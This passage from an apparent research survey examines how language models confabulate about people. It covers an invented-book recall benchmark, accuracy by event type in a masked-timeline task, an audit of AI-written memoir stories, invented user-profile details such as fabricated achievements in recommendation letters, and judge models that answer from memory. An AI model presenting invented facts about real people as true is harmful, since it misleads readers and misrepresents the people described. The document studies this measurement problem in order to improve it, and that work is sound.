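Another kind of test also supplies a text about people's lives, but gives the model credit for noticing that something isn't in the text. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) tested whether models could recall events from an invented book. *Episodic memory* is a psychologist's term for memory of particular events at a particular time and place.

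The team listed dates, places, people and kinds of event, and a program combined one of each into a plan for each chapter of the book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the chapters, and further checks confirmed that each contained its planned details. The long version has 200 chapters and about 100,000 tokens. Because the team invented the book, no model could have been trained on it, and the correct answers can be taken from the plans.

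Each question supplies some details and asks for others, such as all the dates when a certain person appeared. No event matches 180 of the long book's 686 questions. Some of these name a person who isn't in the book, and others combine details that never occur together. For example, if one chapter had Ekeland in Bodø and another had somebody else in Tromsø, a question might ask for the key events involving Ekeland in Tromsø. The wording implies that there were some, but the right answer is that there were none.

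The table gives average scores on the simpler recall questions, 150 with no matching event and 150 with exactly one. A judge model compared the answers with the plans. The score is an F1, but for questions with no match, the published averages and spreads are consistent with scoring 1 for reporting no events and 0 for naming any.

| Model and method | No matching event | One matching event |
|---|---|---|
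| o1-mini, whole book in the input | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole book | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved paragraphs | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, whole book | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole book | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the answers | 0.00 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o gave the best balance, but it still invented an answer to about 16 per cent of the questions that had none. o1-mini almost never did, mainly because it seldom found any event, even when there was one in the book. It scored 0.05 on questions with one answer. Llama-3.1-8B similarly rejected invented things but also declined most real questions.

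The last row shows how training can produce confabulation. Huet and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions about the book that each had exactly one matching event. The fine-tuned model did very well on questions of that kind but invented an answer to every question with no matching event, probably because its training set had no examples where the right answer was "none". Without fine-tuning, the same model, given the text of the book, avoided inventing an answer about half of the time.

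These models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because the book is a complete record of its characters' planned events, so a claim that Ekeland did something in Tromsø would be false, not just unverified. The chapters are also independent of one another, so a model can't infer a missing event from the events around it, as it can in the masked-timeline task.

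A model's score on the book doesn't predict how it will treat a real person's timeline, where causes and habits link the events and often make a good guess possible. But a tester could combine the two designs by asking about both a hidden event and a year in which the person appears in no document, and letting the model answer that the timeline contains nothing for that year. If the model supplied an event anyway, without expressing doubt, the tester could count it as an unsupported claim, even though the person may well have done something that year.

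## How results differ by type of event

In Sui and colleagues' masked-timeline task, models were much better at supplying a missing job than a missing opinion. The cause is uncertain, and the difference doesn't show which types of event a model is most likely to invent.

### The five types

o3 gave every event in the timelines exactly one of five labels, which the team defined in its instructions:

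| Type | What the event reports |
|---|---|
| Role | a status, appointment, position or credit, such as a job, a title or a part in a film |
| Relational | a relationship, affiliation or interaction with other people |
| Agentive | something the person does, including travelling, attending and publishing |
| Observational | something the person sees or records without being the main actor |
| Cognitive | a belief, attitude or intention, a change in one, or an opinion the person expresses |

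A longer timeline for Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist, could contain all five:

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Ekeland works with a fellow student on a survey of children's teeth. | relational |
| 2011 | Ekeland opens her own dental practice in Bodø. | agentive |
| 2012 | Ekeland is treasurer of the local dental association. | role |
| 2013 | Ekeland watches the town council vote against fluoride in drinking water. | observational |
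| 2013 | Ekeland concludes that fluoride would help poor children more than free check-ups. | cognitive |
| 2014 | Ekeland argues in a Bodø newspaper for fluoride in drinking water. | agentive or cognitive |

The last event is borderline because, under the definitions, publishing an article is agentive but expressing an opinion is cognitive. The instruction to use the most specific label doesn't resolve this. Other events are nearly as hard to classify, since an association's treasurer is also affiliated with it. The type scores therefore depend partly on how o3 classified such events.

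### The scores

The table gives the average accuracy of all the models. The combined figure is the mean of the runs with and without the type label in the prompt.

| Type | Without label | With label | Gain | Combined | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 42.2% | 47.3% | +5.1 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| Relational | 39.4% | 43.4% | +4.0 | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| Agentive | 37.0% | 38.5% | +1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
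| Observational | 35.7% | 36.7% | +1.0 | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Cognitive | 24.3% | 25.4% | +1.1 | 24.9% | 75.1% |

The combined figures are the shares of hidden events that the models reconstructed closely enough to count as correct. Neither these figures nor those in the last column measure how often the models confabulate, because the task forces them to guess.

The averages appear to cover all seven prompts, including the one that instructs the model to give a false answer, so scores would probably be somewhat higher with a plain instruction.

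The order of the middle types is uncertain, because Sui and colleagues don't report how many events of each type they tested and the results for different models are far from independent. More than half of the events (59.1 per cent) were missed by at least ten models, and only 2.2 per cent were answered correctly by every model. Of the events missed by at least one of any two models, typically 60 to 70 per cent were missed by both. If each model missed 60 per cent of events independently, that figure would be about 43 per cent. A few unusually hard events could therefore lower a type's score for nearly all the models at once. The 1.6-point difference between agentive and observational events could easily be due to chance, but the 11-point drop to cognitive events is probably real.

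Naming the type helped most with roles and relationships. The word "role" narrows the answer to something like "Ekeland becomes" followed by a position, and the rest of the timeline suggests which positions are likely. The word "cognitive" indicates only that Ekeland thought something. But the label also indicates what form the sentence should take, and a sentence in the right form may score higher even if its content is no better. GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat improved notably on roles, while several Qwen models and Gemma-3-27B gained little or lost accuracy on some of the other types.

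### Sentence length, timeline length and position

Accuracy also varied with factors other than event type. The next table divides events into quarters by the length of the hidden sentence and people into quarters by the number of events in their timelines.

| Quarter | By sentence length, without label | With label | By timeline length, without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 33.4% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 48.1% |
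| Second | 36.1% | 39.9% | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Third | 39.7% | 42.6% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Longest | 46.6% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 35.2% |

Sui and colleagues suggest that longer events help because they provide more local context. But the hidden sentence isn't in the model's input, so its length can't help directly. People with long hidden sentences may also have more detailed sentences in the rest of their timelines, which are in the input. Or story-emb, the embedding model that compares the sentences, may tend to give longer sentences higher scores.

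The team describes accuracy as falling when timelines get longer, but accuracy is higher in the second quarter than in the first. The overall correlation is weak, at −0.173. The evidence for it is also much weaker than the published p-value of about $10^{-38}$ suggests, because the calculation appears to count every model's result for the same person as a separate observation, and there were only 156 people.

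Models rebuilt 45.0 per cent of events at the beginning of a timeline, 38.1 per cent in the middle and 33.7 per cent at the end. One reason may be that the team told o3, which sorted the events, to put undated ones last unless it could infer where they belonged, so the models had no date to work from for some events near the end.

Position could also affect the comparison of types, because opinions are probably harder to date than appointments. But even if every role event came first in its timeline and every cognitive event came last, position would explain only about 11 of the 20 points between the two types. Sentence length could explain about 13 points in a similarly extreme case. Together they could account for a good part of the gap, but working out how much would require the scores for each type at each length and position, which the paper doesn't give.

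### OLMo-2 and the other models

The OLMo-2 models scored lower than the others on every type of event, with the largest difference for roles. They were the only models whose training data Sui and colleagues could search for the people in the test.

| Type | OLMo-2, without label | Others, without label | Difference | OLMo-2, with label | Others, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 35.9% | 43.9% | 8.0 | 41.8% | 48.9% |
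| Relational | 37.2% | 40.0% | 2.8 | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| Agentive | 33.6% | 38.0% | 4.4 | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Observational | 31.6% | 36.8% | 5.2 | 32.9% | 37.8% |
| Cognitive | 22.4% | 24.8% | 2.4 | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Three of the four OLMo-2 models did best on relational events, while all the others did best on roles. The other models also lost more accuracy from the beginning to the end of a timeline, 12.0 points compared with 8.6. Sui and colleagues point out that both patterns would make sense if those models had memorised biographical facts, which often concern jobs and early life.

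A simpler explanation is size, since one of the four OLMo-2 models has only 1 billion weights, while the smallest of the other models has 4 billion. Across all prompts without the label, that small model averages 25.0 per cent. Leaving it out raises the OLMo-2 average from 34.2 to 37.2 per cent, close to the others' 39.1, so it accounts for most of the general difference between the groups.

That model probably doesn't explain the whole difference on roles. It would have to score about 12 per cent on role events for the other three OLMo-2 models to average 43.9 per cent, which seems unlikely given that it scores 25 per cent overall. The rest of the difference could come from memorised facts or from the greater general ability of models such as GPT-5-chat. The published figures can't separate these two causes, because the team compared models of similar ability only on overall accuracy.

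### What explains the gap between roles and opinions

Memorised facts about the people in the test can't be the main explanation. Without the label, OLMo-2 scores 13.5 points higher on roles than on cognitive events, compared with 19.1 points for the other models. If the search was roughly right and OLMo-2 had read very little about these people, about 70 per cent of the other models' gap would exist without memorised facts about them. A different explanation, which remains possible, is that a model could have learned from famous biographies what careers usually look like.

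Mistakes in the type labels are also unlikely to explain the gap. Annotators found that about one label in fifteen was wrong. Random mistakes would mix the types together and make their scores more alike, so the true gap would be slightly larger than the measured one.

That leaves three explanations that the data can't separate:

- Roles are more stereotyped than opinions. There are only so many offices in a dental association, and people who hold one office often go on to hold another.
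- Opinions leave fewer traces in the events around them, which is the explanation Sui and colleagues suggest. If Ekeland became treasurer in 2012, a later event might mention the association's accounts. Nothing else in her timeline may depend on her private view of free check-ups.
- The scoring may favour roles. story-emb puts most weight on the course of a story, so "Ekeland becomes treasurer" and "Ekeland becomes secretary" may well count as a match, although one of them is false. An opinion has little plot to compare.

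Scoring errors could explain the whole gap between roles and cognitive events only if they were heavily skewed against cognitive events. The cut-off for a match gives a different result from the human annotator on roughly one event in five. If it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at that rate for every type, the models actually got the gist of about 41 per cent of roles and 8 per cent of cognitive events. For the two types to be equally easy, the cut-off would have to reject about two thirds of the good answers on cognitive events. Nobody has published a check of the cut-off for each type separately, but it would take little work because the annotator's scores for 30 people already exist.

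A simple experiment could distinguish between the other two explanations. The tester would repeat the task with the rest of the timeline hidden, giving the model only the person's name, the date and the type of event. Much of the advantage for roles should remain if it comes from stereotypes, but it should mostly disappear if it comes from traces in nearby events.

### Other ways of dividing up a life

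Other researchers have split answers about people by kind of fact, though none of the studies below uses these five types. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in six fields for each of 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. He compared its answers with Wikidata, then checked the mismatches against DBpedia, another public database.

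| Field | Values given | Found in neither database | Recorded values recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 1,204 | 40.4% | 58.8% |
| Death date | 1,076 | 73.1% | 18.5% |
| Birth date | 1,085 | 73.3% | 18.3% |
| Birthplace | 1,134 | 80.3% | 12.9% |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 80.3% | 32.6% |
| Influences | 424 | 89.6% | 11.7% |

Citizenship has the best results by far. It is also the easiest item to guess, because there are few countries to choose from and a philosopher's name often suggests the right one. This fits the stereotype explanation. Field of work, the closest of the six items to a role, ties for second worst in the third column but is second best in the last. The model often listed several fields for one philosopher, so it found more of the recorded ones but also added many that the databases lack.

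The figures for influences are hard to interpret because that field is often empty in Wikidata. In the following two cases, the mismatch was a verification failure rather than a confabulation. Wikidata lists no influences for the philosopher Kuno Fischer, so the model's answers, Hegel and Kant, both counted against it. For Carl Stumpf, Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano, but the model answered Franz Brentano, which is very probably true because Stumpf was Brentano's student.

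Birth dates give a clearer result because each person has only one. The model supplied 1,085 dates for 1,527 philosophers, and 795 of those dates appeared in neither database. That is 73 per cent of the dates and 52 per cent of the philosophers. The matching rule accepts a date with the right year and month but the wrong day, so some of the accepted dates are also wrong. These figures don't separate dates the model invented from errors it learned. For Fischer, the model gave the right year, 1824, but the wrong month and day.

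Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, asked about ordinary people instead. They tested 50 personal features with 303 residents of the European Union, and GPT-4o was right at least 60 per cent of the time on 11 of them, including gender, hair and eye colour, languages and sexual orientation. A model could get many of these right for Marit Ekeland because her name suggests a Norwegian woman. Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o could predict blue eyes even though brown is the most common colour worldwide, but a name can suggest that someone comes from northern Europe, where blue eyes are much more common. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell knowledge from plausible inference. The same difficulty applies to the career facts that survived checking in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*.

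A precision score for each kind of fact also leaves out the facts that a model declines to state, so it can't show whether the model abstains more readily on some kinds than on others. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, or to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as in any other of the ten categories of subject. All of these people have Wikipedia articles, so the researchers suspect that the model abstained deliberately, possibly because of safety training. The evidence supported 69.1 per cent of the claims it did make about people.

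*HalluVerse25* (2025) sorts false sentences from biographies into entity, relation and sentence errors. It used a model to insert these errors deliberately, for example by changing "collaborated with" to "supervised". Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether a detector notices a false relationship, but not to measure how often models invent one.

The results for philosophers and for ordinary people fit the idea that models do best on facts, such as citizenship or languages, that they can guess from a category. None of these studies confirms or contradicts the order of the five types, or reports separate figures for witnessed events or private opinions.

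### A study that would measure confabulation by type

A true confabulation rate needs questions that a model can decline to answer, and a check on the source of each wrong answer. One could obtain it as follows:

1. Choose about 300 little-documented people whose letters, diaries or own testimony cover all five types, with consent from those who are alive. Include a smaller group of famous people to confirm that the models can answer such questions at all.
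2. Write one question of each type about each person, with a single short answer in the record. Match the types as closely as possible for the length of the answer, the precision of the date and the stage of life.
3. Add questions with a false premise, such as why Ekeland changed her mind about fluoride when she has testified that she never did.
4. Ask each question ten times in new conversations. Tell the model that "I don't know" scores zero and a wrong answer loses a point. Run the test once with the question alone and once with the rest of the timeline.
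5. Have people grade the answers as correct, partly correct, refused, hedged, simple error or confabulation, without knowing which model wrote them.

The tester would calculate the confabulation rate from one randomly chosen answer to each question, because counting all ten would make the sample look larger than it is. The other nine would show whether the answer varies. With 300 questions of each type, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between confabulation rates of 20 and 30 per cent.

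Two existing schemes would help with grading. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a benchmark on politicians, grades biographies entry by entry under headings such as party, occupation, education and relatives, with separate codes for a missing date and an incomplete post. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) divides claims about a user into those the evidence states, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. Separating stereotypes from fabrications would be especially useful, because "She probably speaks Norwegian" and "She speaks fluent Sami" may both lack support in Ekeland's papers, but only the second would look like an invention.

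The order of the types could turn out very differently from the order in the masked-timeline task. Here are invented results for 100 questions of two types:

| Result | Role | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 20 |
| Refused | 5 | 60 |
| Hedged error | 5 | 5 |
| Simple error | 10 | 3 |
| Confabulation | 35 | 12 |

This model is much more accurate about roles than about opinions, yet it confabulates about roles nearly three times as often because it usually declines to guess at opinions. The published scores don't rule out this pattern.

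The tester should also ask each model for a free-form biography and label its claims by type, because a model that chooses its own subject matter may seldom mention opinions. If a biography contains 20 claims about jobs, 2 of them invented, and 2 claims about opinions, 1 of them invented, then opinions have the higher confabulation rate (50% against 10%) but jobs account for more of the false claims. Some claims will be impossible to check against the record, and this is probably more common for opinions and witnessed events than for jobs. The tester should therefore report the confabulation rate for each type as a range, from the rate with unverifiable claims excluded to the rate with all of them counted as inventions.

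## Checking memoirs and user profiles written by a model

When a language model writes a memoir, a tester may be able to disprove only a few of its claims, even though many more can't be confirmed. In August 2026, one of the first employees of the software company Evernote published an audit of 366 short stories about her life that OpenAI models had written in her voice. Her records confirmed 12 of the stories, contradicted 19, and left the other 335 undecided.

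The profiles that chatbots build of their users can also contain invented details. These profiles are easier to check because the conversation is a complete record of what the user told the model.

### A personal story for every day of the year

The stories come from a book with an entry for every date, including 29 February. Each entry pairs a quotation with an anecdote from her life. The models' documented inputs were a template, two finished sample days and the day's quotation. The models did not have her memoirs or other papers. According to recovered chat logs, o3-pro designed the template in July 2025, and GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high wrote entries from it. A coding program also ran the prompt once, with a model not named in the logs. Nobody can tell which model wrote which day, so the results describe the whole process rather than any single model.

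The model could hardly avoid inventing material, because the two sample days contained some personal facts but the book needed hundreds more stories. A human ghostwriter with the same brief would have had to call her or make things up. As in the masked-timeline task, a high failure rate is therefore weak evidence about how readily a model invents when it is free to decline.

### Scoring a scene instead of a claim

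The audit gives each day one verdict, on its central scene. Suppose a model writes this for Marit Ekeland, the invented dentist: "In my second winter in Bodø, a fisherman came to my practice at closing time with a broken tooth. He had no money, so he paid me with a cod." If we scored atomic claims, the model would get credit for Ekeland's profession, practice and town. But a reader will remember the fisherman, and the scene verdict depends on him alone. A scene can fail even when several of its sentences are true, so a scene-level failure rate can't be compared with an error rate per claim.

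There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example for Ekeland | Days in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | a source confirms the scene | She argued for fluoride in a Bodø newspaper. | 12 (3.3%) |
| Weak | the setting, person or employer is real, but no source supports the scene | A fisherman paid her with a cod. | 227 (62.0%) |
| Unverified | nothing in the record connects with the scene | A stranger on a night train taught her to listen. | 108 (29.5%) |
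| Contradicted | a source disproves a detail | She was a ship's doctor before she opened her practice. | 19 (5.2%) |

The last three verdicts together cover 354 days, a verification-failure rate of 96.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 94.4 to 98.1). The record disproved only 5.2 per cent of the scenes. If the verdicts are right, the true share of false scenes is between 5.2 and 96.7 per cent.

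It is probably much closer to the higher one. Some of the unconfirmed facts in GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia may have been in its training data, but these models were describing private moments in one woman's life without her papers. If a scene missing from her records was true, it was a lucky guess. Some scenes may be ordinary enough to guess correctly, such as staying late at the office, which most people who have worked at a start-up have done.

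### What survived and what kept coming back

The 12 verified days contain fewer than 12 distinct memories. Four of the days are about Evernote, and three of those mention that she was its eighth employee. Two others are about living on a sailboat. Most of the rest concern her working life, including a job at the games publisher THQ and an interview at Kodak. A professional biography might include most of these facts. The models could have learned them from public text or copied them from the sample days, and the audit does not establish which. January, February, March, June, July and August have no verified scenes.

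Some of the false stories recurred across entries. Of the 19 contradicted days, three involve children she does not have, three an adult car crash and three an ocean voyage. Five more involve a conference called AntarctiConf. The crash and the voyage resemble real events, since she had a serious car accident as a teenager and has lived on a boat. In a long chat, an early invention stays in the model's input and can influence later entries, which might explain the repetition. She did not keep the prompts that would show whether this happened.

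Repeated questioning tends to miss a falsehood that returns this often. The audit tried to count it by keyword, which isn't reliable either. The search for the adult car crash flagged 30 May, a verified day about the teenage accident, and the paper's two lists of affected days do not match.

### Why the raters disagreed

Agents based on Anthropic's Claude assigned the 366 verdicts, and the woman ruled on only four critical points. She could probably settle many of the undecided days from memory, but the audit leaves a blind human check for later work.

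To test the verdicts, two more model raters each judged a sample of 60 days. The first had seen the overall totals and the original verdicts for two days outside its sample, and the second had seen neither.

| | First re-rater | Second re-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether the scene was verified | 57 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Agreed on the exact verdict | 38 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Exact matches expected by chance | about 24 | about 34 |
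| Cohen's kappa for the four verdicts | 0.387 | 0.573 |

The audit gives no kappa for the first row because kappa is uninformative when nearly every label is the same. The raters agreed that almost no scene had support, but they agreed much less about how the scenes failed.

The entry for 22 January shows why. It includes the sentence "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." Her records document the job thoroughly, but the figure appears nowhere in them. A keyword search finds "four hundred and eighty hours", but in a passage about an unrelated training event. The original rater chose "unverified" because nothing in the records supports the claim. Both re-raters chose "weak" because the employer is real. Either verdict fits the rules, because they refer to a real setting without defining one. Thirteen of the first re-rater's 22 disagreements with the original verdicts were between these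 two labels.

She later proposed a rule for breaking such ties. A scene would count as weak only if it contains a specific, datable thing from the record. A real employer mentioned as background would not be enough. Under this rule, 22 January would be unverified, but the published verdicts do not follow it.

According to the audit, the typical failure is an invented scene in a real setting, but its ratings support this less firmly than it suggests. The first re-rater used "weak" and "unverified" for 43 per cent of ratings each. The second used "weak" for 82 per cent of its sample. A later rater, who saw only short extracts from her papers, used it for 27 per cent of 60 original entries.

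The share of contradicted scenes is also less certain than the published confidence interval of 3.3 to 8.0 per cent suggests, because the interval does not account for differences between raters. The original rater had marked two days as contradicted in each sample, and each re-rater agreed on only one. The first re-rater also marked five other days as contradicted.

### The same test with newer models and her own papers

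On 22 August 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote new entries for 60 of the dates from the original inputs. GPT-5.4 also wrote a second set with extracts from the woman's papers in its input. New raters then judged all the entries without knowing which model had written them.

| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2025 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
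| GPT-5.4, original inputs | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, original inputs | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with extracts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

Newer models did no better with the same inputs, which is unsurprising because they still have no access to a stranger's memories. The extracts helped, and the difference between 10 verified scenes and none is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), although the confidence interval for the last failure rate runs from 72.0 to 90.7 per cent.

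This was a crude form of grounding, which means giving a model source documents and telling it to write only from them. A program took up to six keywords from the day's quotation and gave the model the six three-line passages that contained the most keywords. For a quotation about patience, the model might have received six passages that contained the word "patience" but no story. A better search, or a person choosing suitable anecdotes, could well have produced more verified scenes.

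The scoring would also have penalized GPT-5.4 for following its instructions for the second set, which were to say when it did not know. Raters had to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing checkable, so an entry in which the model admitted having no suitable story would have counted as a failure. The 24 unverified entries may include some of these. The public data leave out the texts to protect the woman's privacy, so outsiders can't count the admissions without asking her for the entries.

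The way extracts were chosen for the raters may also have favoured the grounded entries. A program found the extracts by searching for words in the entry, so it would have found an entry's source more easily if the entry borrowed wording from her papers.

The audit is a preprint about one person, who is also its author. An anonymous language model drafted the text and the analysis scripts, and Claude checked them. An outside reviewer caught that an earlier version wrongly described the verdicts as human work. The preprint discloses all this. The author also discarded a first round of ratings because the agent that made them had generated the entries. The counts can be reproduced from the published verdicts, but the accuracy of those verdicts depends on how well models read papers that few people besides the author have seen.

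To fix the book, she proposes deleting the scene and keeping the reflection on days without a confirmed story. This would remove most of the anecdotes, and nobody has tested how readers respond to the result.

### Autobiographies written from interviews

A memoir project can avoid much of the confabulation by collecting the person's stories before the model starts writing. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews a person over several sessions, splits the answers into separate memories and writes an autobiography from them. The writing program has to link its sentences to the stored memories and add nothing else.

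For the main accuracy test, GPT-4o mini role-played four real people using their Wikipedia biographies. It answered 20 questions in each of ten sessions, and a judge model compared every claim in the resulting autobiography with those answers. Across three writing models and two versions of the software, the answers supported between 96.4 and 99.9 per cent of the claims.

The two tests measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the memoir audit. If 98 per cent of claims have support and errors are independent, a scene with ten claims is fully supported about 82 per cent of the time. Talaei and colleagues also checked the autobiographies only against the interviews. If GPT-4o mini invented a childhood memory for the economist Esther Duflo, one of the four, and the autobiography repeated it, the claim would have counted as supported.

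Real people can notice errors that this check misses. In an earlier trial of a prototype with 20 adults, participants found hallucinations in their finished autobiographies. Even so, the interview results suggest models invent far less when someone supplies the story and asks them only to write it up.

### What models add to three facts

*HaluMem* is one of several recent attempts to measure inventions about a chatbot's own user.

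A 2025 benchmark tests separately for errors in extracting facts from a conversation, updating them and answering questions about them. *The Personalization Mirage*, published in August 2026, focuses on what models add when they have very little information.

The study uses 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. Each model gets only three statements by the user. For example, one user mentions working as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, going rock climbing last weekend and having a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then answers six requests, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers of 12 models into 143,616 claims and sorted them into the study's four groups. Stereotypes and fabrications together count as *over-inference*.

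| Request | Stated | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write me a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Guess what stresses me most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write my dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
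| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The rate of over-inference varied less between models than between requests. It averaged 41.6 per cent across the 12 models, ranging from 35.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Rates were lower for users who defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights (37.0 per cent), than for users who fitted them (44.8 per cent).

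Much of this over-inference is not confabulation. The request about the home asks what the model thinks it looks like, which invites a guess. The labels also ignore expressions of doubt, so "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" counts as a stereotype. The judge even had to treat "The user is planning a weekend trip" as unsupported when the user had just asked for a weekend itinerary. The study describes its rates as upper bounds for requests of this kind.

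The letter of recommendation is a more serious case. When asked for a convincing letter, the models invented achievements such as "mentored junior colleagues". An employer who reads the letter cannot tell that the model had only three casual remarks to work from.

A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge about over-inference on 95 per cent of them. The annotator was slightly stricter, and if the same pattern of disagreement held for all the claims, the average over-inference rate would be about 45 per cent instead of 41.6.

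In a small pilot, the models also kept written profiles of two users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's average profile grew from 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The prompt encouraged this growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

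### Asking a model to audit itself

After each answer, the model had to list its own claims about the user and sort them into the same four groups. If models did this well, a developer could have them remove invented claims before saving a profile.

| Model | Over-inference by its own count | Over-inference by the judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
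| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, the two counts have a rank correlation of −0.60, so models with lower counts of their own over-inference tended to have more of it. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero (−0.90 to +0.06), and the result depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation shrinks to about −0.33, which is easily compatible with chance for ten models. This evidence is too weak to establish a negative relationship, so the safer conclusion is that a model's own count is no guide to which model invents less.

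Comparisons within one model worked better. The researchers tested whether a model's own count could identify the answers that the judge rated worse than that model's median. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus.

The study presents this as evidence of a moderate ability to rank individual claims, but it compared whole answers. A model could score well by reporting more guesswork when describing a home than when choosing a gift, even if it could not tell which details of the home it had invented. A direct test would compare the model's labels with the judge's for each claim. The published data do not allow this because the model and the judge split the answers differently. On average, GPT-5.5 divided its answers into about 34 claims and the judge divided them into 12.

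The models made far fewer mistakes when the researchers simply asked what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found between 0.7 and 4.6 per cent of those claims incorrect. The researchers contrast this with the 41.6 per cent rate of over-inference, but an incorrect claim is not the same as an unsupported one, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a prompt that asks for reasonable inferences probably produces a more careful profile than one that asks for a dating biography.

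### What ChatGPT remembers about real users

Chatbots in ordinary use have many more than three facts to draw on. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. They found 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, a store of notes about the user that it can use in later chats. Users had explicitly asked for only 4 per cent of these entries.

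GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may be accurate, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. One such entry gave the user's name after the user asked for a cover letter and attached a file.

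The abstract reports a higher figure, that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. But 84 per cent is the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A long history contains most common words, so this overlap is poor evidence that a memory is true. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative, and they averaged nearly as high when it had only the user's messages from the same conversation (4.11 out of 5) as when it had the full history (4.25).

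By this measure, about 9 per cent of the saved memories had weak support or none, far below the rates in *The Personalization Mirage*. The judges and scales differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. ChatGPT was making short notes on what someone had just written, while the models in the benchmark had to write a page from three remarks.

ChatGPT's saved memories still contained small additions. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but not what the user wrote. *The Personalization Mirage* recommends that memory systems mark each entry as stated, inferred from a particular message or generated without evidence. If the entry linked back to the request, the user could see where it came from and correct it if it was wrong.

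## Testing the judge and stating the uncertainty

A judge model usually decides which of a model's claims count as false, and judge models make mistakes. The tester therefore needs human labels for some of the claims, a way to correct the measured rate of false claims if the judge disagrees with the human labels, and a margin of error.

### Judges that answer from memory

A judge should mark a claim as supported only if the record supports it. But the judge may have learned about the person during its training, and it may use that knowledge when the record doesn't cover the claim.

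*When the Text Is Silent* tested three models for this in October 2026, using 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed. For each celebrity, the researchers wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others left out job, age, country and gender, and mentioned only a detail such as joining a choir. The same texts also appeared with up to four control names, one of them synthetic. The models had to label the four attributes from the text alone and answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't support a label.

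When the text contradicted the facts of the celebrity's life, all three models followed the text. When the text didn't give a job, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never supplied one, but GPT-5.6 Luna often did. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Luna gave the celebrity's real attribute for the celebrity's name than for the synthetic name.

| Attribute | Standard instructions | Threat to remove inaccurate annotators | Bonus for specific labels | Name masked |
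|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Age | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 0 |
| Country | 6.8 | 16.6 | 14.6 | 0 |

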